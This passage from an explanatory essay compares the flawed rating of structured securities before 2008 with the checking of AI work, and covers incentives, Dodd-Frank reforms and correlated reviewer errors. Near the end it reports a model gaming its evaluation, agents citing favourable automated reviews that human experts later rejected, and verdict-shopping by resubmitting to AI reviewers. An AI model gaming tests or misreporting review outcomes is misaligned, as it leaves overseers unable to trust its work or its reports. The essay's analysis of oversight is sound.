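Complexity only partly explains why a small mistake about house prices did so much damage. Froeba (2010), a former Moody's executive who had led the team that rated collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), told the commission that most of them had stayed highly stable through the crisis. CLOs pool business loans, using the same pooling and tranching. Froeba had a reason to defend them, but his account fits the simulation, in which the senior tranches of simple pools held up far better than tranches of tranches.

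The agencies' incentives explain why their mistakes mostly favoured sellers. But issuers also paid for ratings of corporate bonds, which didn't collapse in the same way. A 2005 report from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, concluded that the conflict of interest was no worse for structured products, and that agencies would protect their reputations. Concern for reputation restrains agencies only weakly when a wrong rating takes years to show. Structured products also gave them more room for optimistic assumptions than corporate bonds did.

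A shared false belief about house prices best explains why sellers lost money as well. If the banks had known that their AAA tranches were dangerous, they would have had good reason to sell them all, but they kept many that investors hadn't bought. When the market collapsed in late 2007, they still held hundreds of billions of dollars of low-quality assets, though some were loans waiting to go into new deals. The low capital requirement also encouraged banks to hold AAA tranches, so their holdings are imperfect evidence of what they believed.

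Some people saw the danger and carried on. In a 2006 email, a manager at a rating agency called the CDO market a monster and hoped everyone would be rich and retired before it collapsed. Chuck Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, said in July 2007 that the boom would end but that his bank would keep taking part for now. Executives and fund managers earned fees or bonuses before any losses arrived, and shareholders and clients bore much of the loss. Huang and colleagues modelled the same split, in which the worker who skips a check bears little of the resulting harm.

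The evidence doesn't show how many buyers understood the risk. Coval and colleagues think few investors worried, and argue that yields on senior tranches were too low for the risk. But buyers might accept low yields either because they didn't see the risk or because they wouldn't bear it themselves. First Pacific's phone call is better evidence against complexity as an excuse, because it shows that a professional investor could learn the weakest assumption by asking. It doesn't show how many others asked and bought anyway.

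### The repairs

Coval and colleagues recommended that rating agencies account for uncertainty about the default rate. If the agency in the example with 100 loans thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate is 10% instead of 5%, the senior tranche's chance of a loss rises from 1% to about 5%. Sellers could have created far fewer AAA securities under this method, so they and the agencies they paid had little reason to adopt it.

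The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 changed incentives more directly. It required companies that turn loans into securities to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, with exceptions such as pools of mortgages that meet certain safety standards. It also required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. In 2014, the SEC required sellers to publish data on each loan in public offerings backed by home loans, commercial mortgages or car loans. The SEC also barred staff who sell ratings from helping to decide them, though issuers still pay for most ratings.

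Keeping 5% of the risk may deter a seller less than it seems to. Suppose a seller knows that a $100 million pool will lose $10 million more than buyers expect. If it keeps 5% of every tranche, which the rules allow, it bears $500,000 of the extra loss and passes on the other $9.5 million. If it keeps the most junior $5 million instead, it could lose the full $5 million.

The evidence on whether the reforms worked is thin, partly because they don't cover much of the market. Most new mortgage securities that lack a government guarantee have been sold in private offerings, which are exempt from the loan-level disclosure rule. A US appeals court ruled in 2018 that managers of collateralized loan obligations (CLOs) who buy their loans on the open market don't have to keep 5% of the risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 8% of AAA tranches of CLOs didn't meet S&P's own modelling criteria, based on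 reported values, so some ratings were still more generous than the model supported. CLO managers were also trading in ways that made their pools look safer by those criteria. Nothing like the 2008 collapse has followed, but US house prices haven't fallen as far since, so the reforms haven't faced the same test.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Structured securities before 2008 | AI work now |
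|---|---|---|
| Who pays the checker | The seller | Usually the buyer, though sometimes she pays the company whose model did the work |
| Shared errors | The agencies used versions of the same model | Models from different companies often make the same mistakes |
| Regulation | Banks needed less capital for AAA securities | The EU will require human oversight of some systems, but gives buyers no credit for a high test score |
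| Repetition | Many securities, but all exposed to the same house prices | Some tasks, such as refunds, recur in large numbers, and others, such as a company strategy, happen once |
| Feedback | Years, and only once house prices fell | Minutes for code with good tests, years for a strategy |

Using several AI reviewers to check the same work relies on the same arithmetic as tranching. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, all three will miss a given fault 0.1% of the time. Similarly, if three bonds each have a 10% chance of default, a senior tranche that loses money only when all three default has a 0.1% chance of loss. Both figures assume that failures are independent, which the buyer can't easily test.

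Because buyers choose their own AI reviewers, sellers can't shop for the most lenient one as they did with rating agencies. But the employee or agent whose work needs approval may be able to shop for a favourable verdict. If a reviewer rejects a faulty change 80% of the time and the author can resubmit it unchanged, the change has a 67% chance of being approved within five attempts, assuming each verdict is independent. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents cited a favourable automated review in their final reports, although the human experts later rejected the papers. A company can prevent such shopping by recording every verdict instead of only the last.

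Regulatory reliance on tests of AI systems is so far more a risk than an established practice. If an insurer or regulator let companies skip human review whenever an AI system passed a certain test, companies would benefit from a pass even if the test measured nothing useful. Sellers of AI systems would then have the same incentive to seek easy tests that banks had to seek generous credit ratings.

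For software and other frequent work, the biggest difference from rated securities is faster feedback. A retailer can check a sample of its refunds within days, whereas investors couldn't sample a national fall in house prices. The comparison is closer for work with slow feedback, such as market-entry strategies. It is also closer when thousands of companies use one model, because a shared flaw could hit them all at once, much as falling house prices hit many securities.

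The comparison with AI work also fails in other ways. Banks had borrowed heavily to buy these securities, and when some banks sold in a hurry, prices fell for the other holders. A bad AI-written strategy at one company doesn't reduce the value of another company's strategy. Buyers also couldn't repair a CDO the way they can repair faulty code. In Arora and colleagues' paper, the seller knows which loans are bad, while a company that sells AI often doesn't know which of its system's answers are wrong.

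AI work is harder to check than a mortgage pool because a model can game its test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation, whereas a mortgage pool didn't change because an analyst was studying it. A rating based on such a test could be wrong even if the evaluator were honest, independent and paid by the buyer.

Griffin and Tang compared the model's results with the agency's final ratings and later downgrades, and showed that the agency's adjustments had made its ratings worse. Companies that use AI could make the same comparison if they recorded each automated verdict, the final decision and the outcome. They could then see whether the people who overrule their AI reviewers are correcting mistakes or letting faults through.
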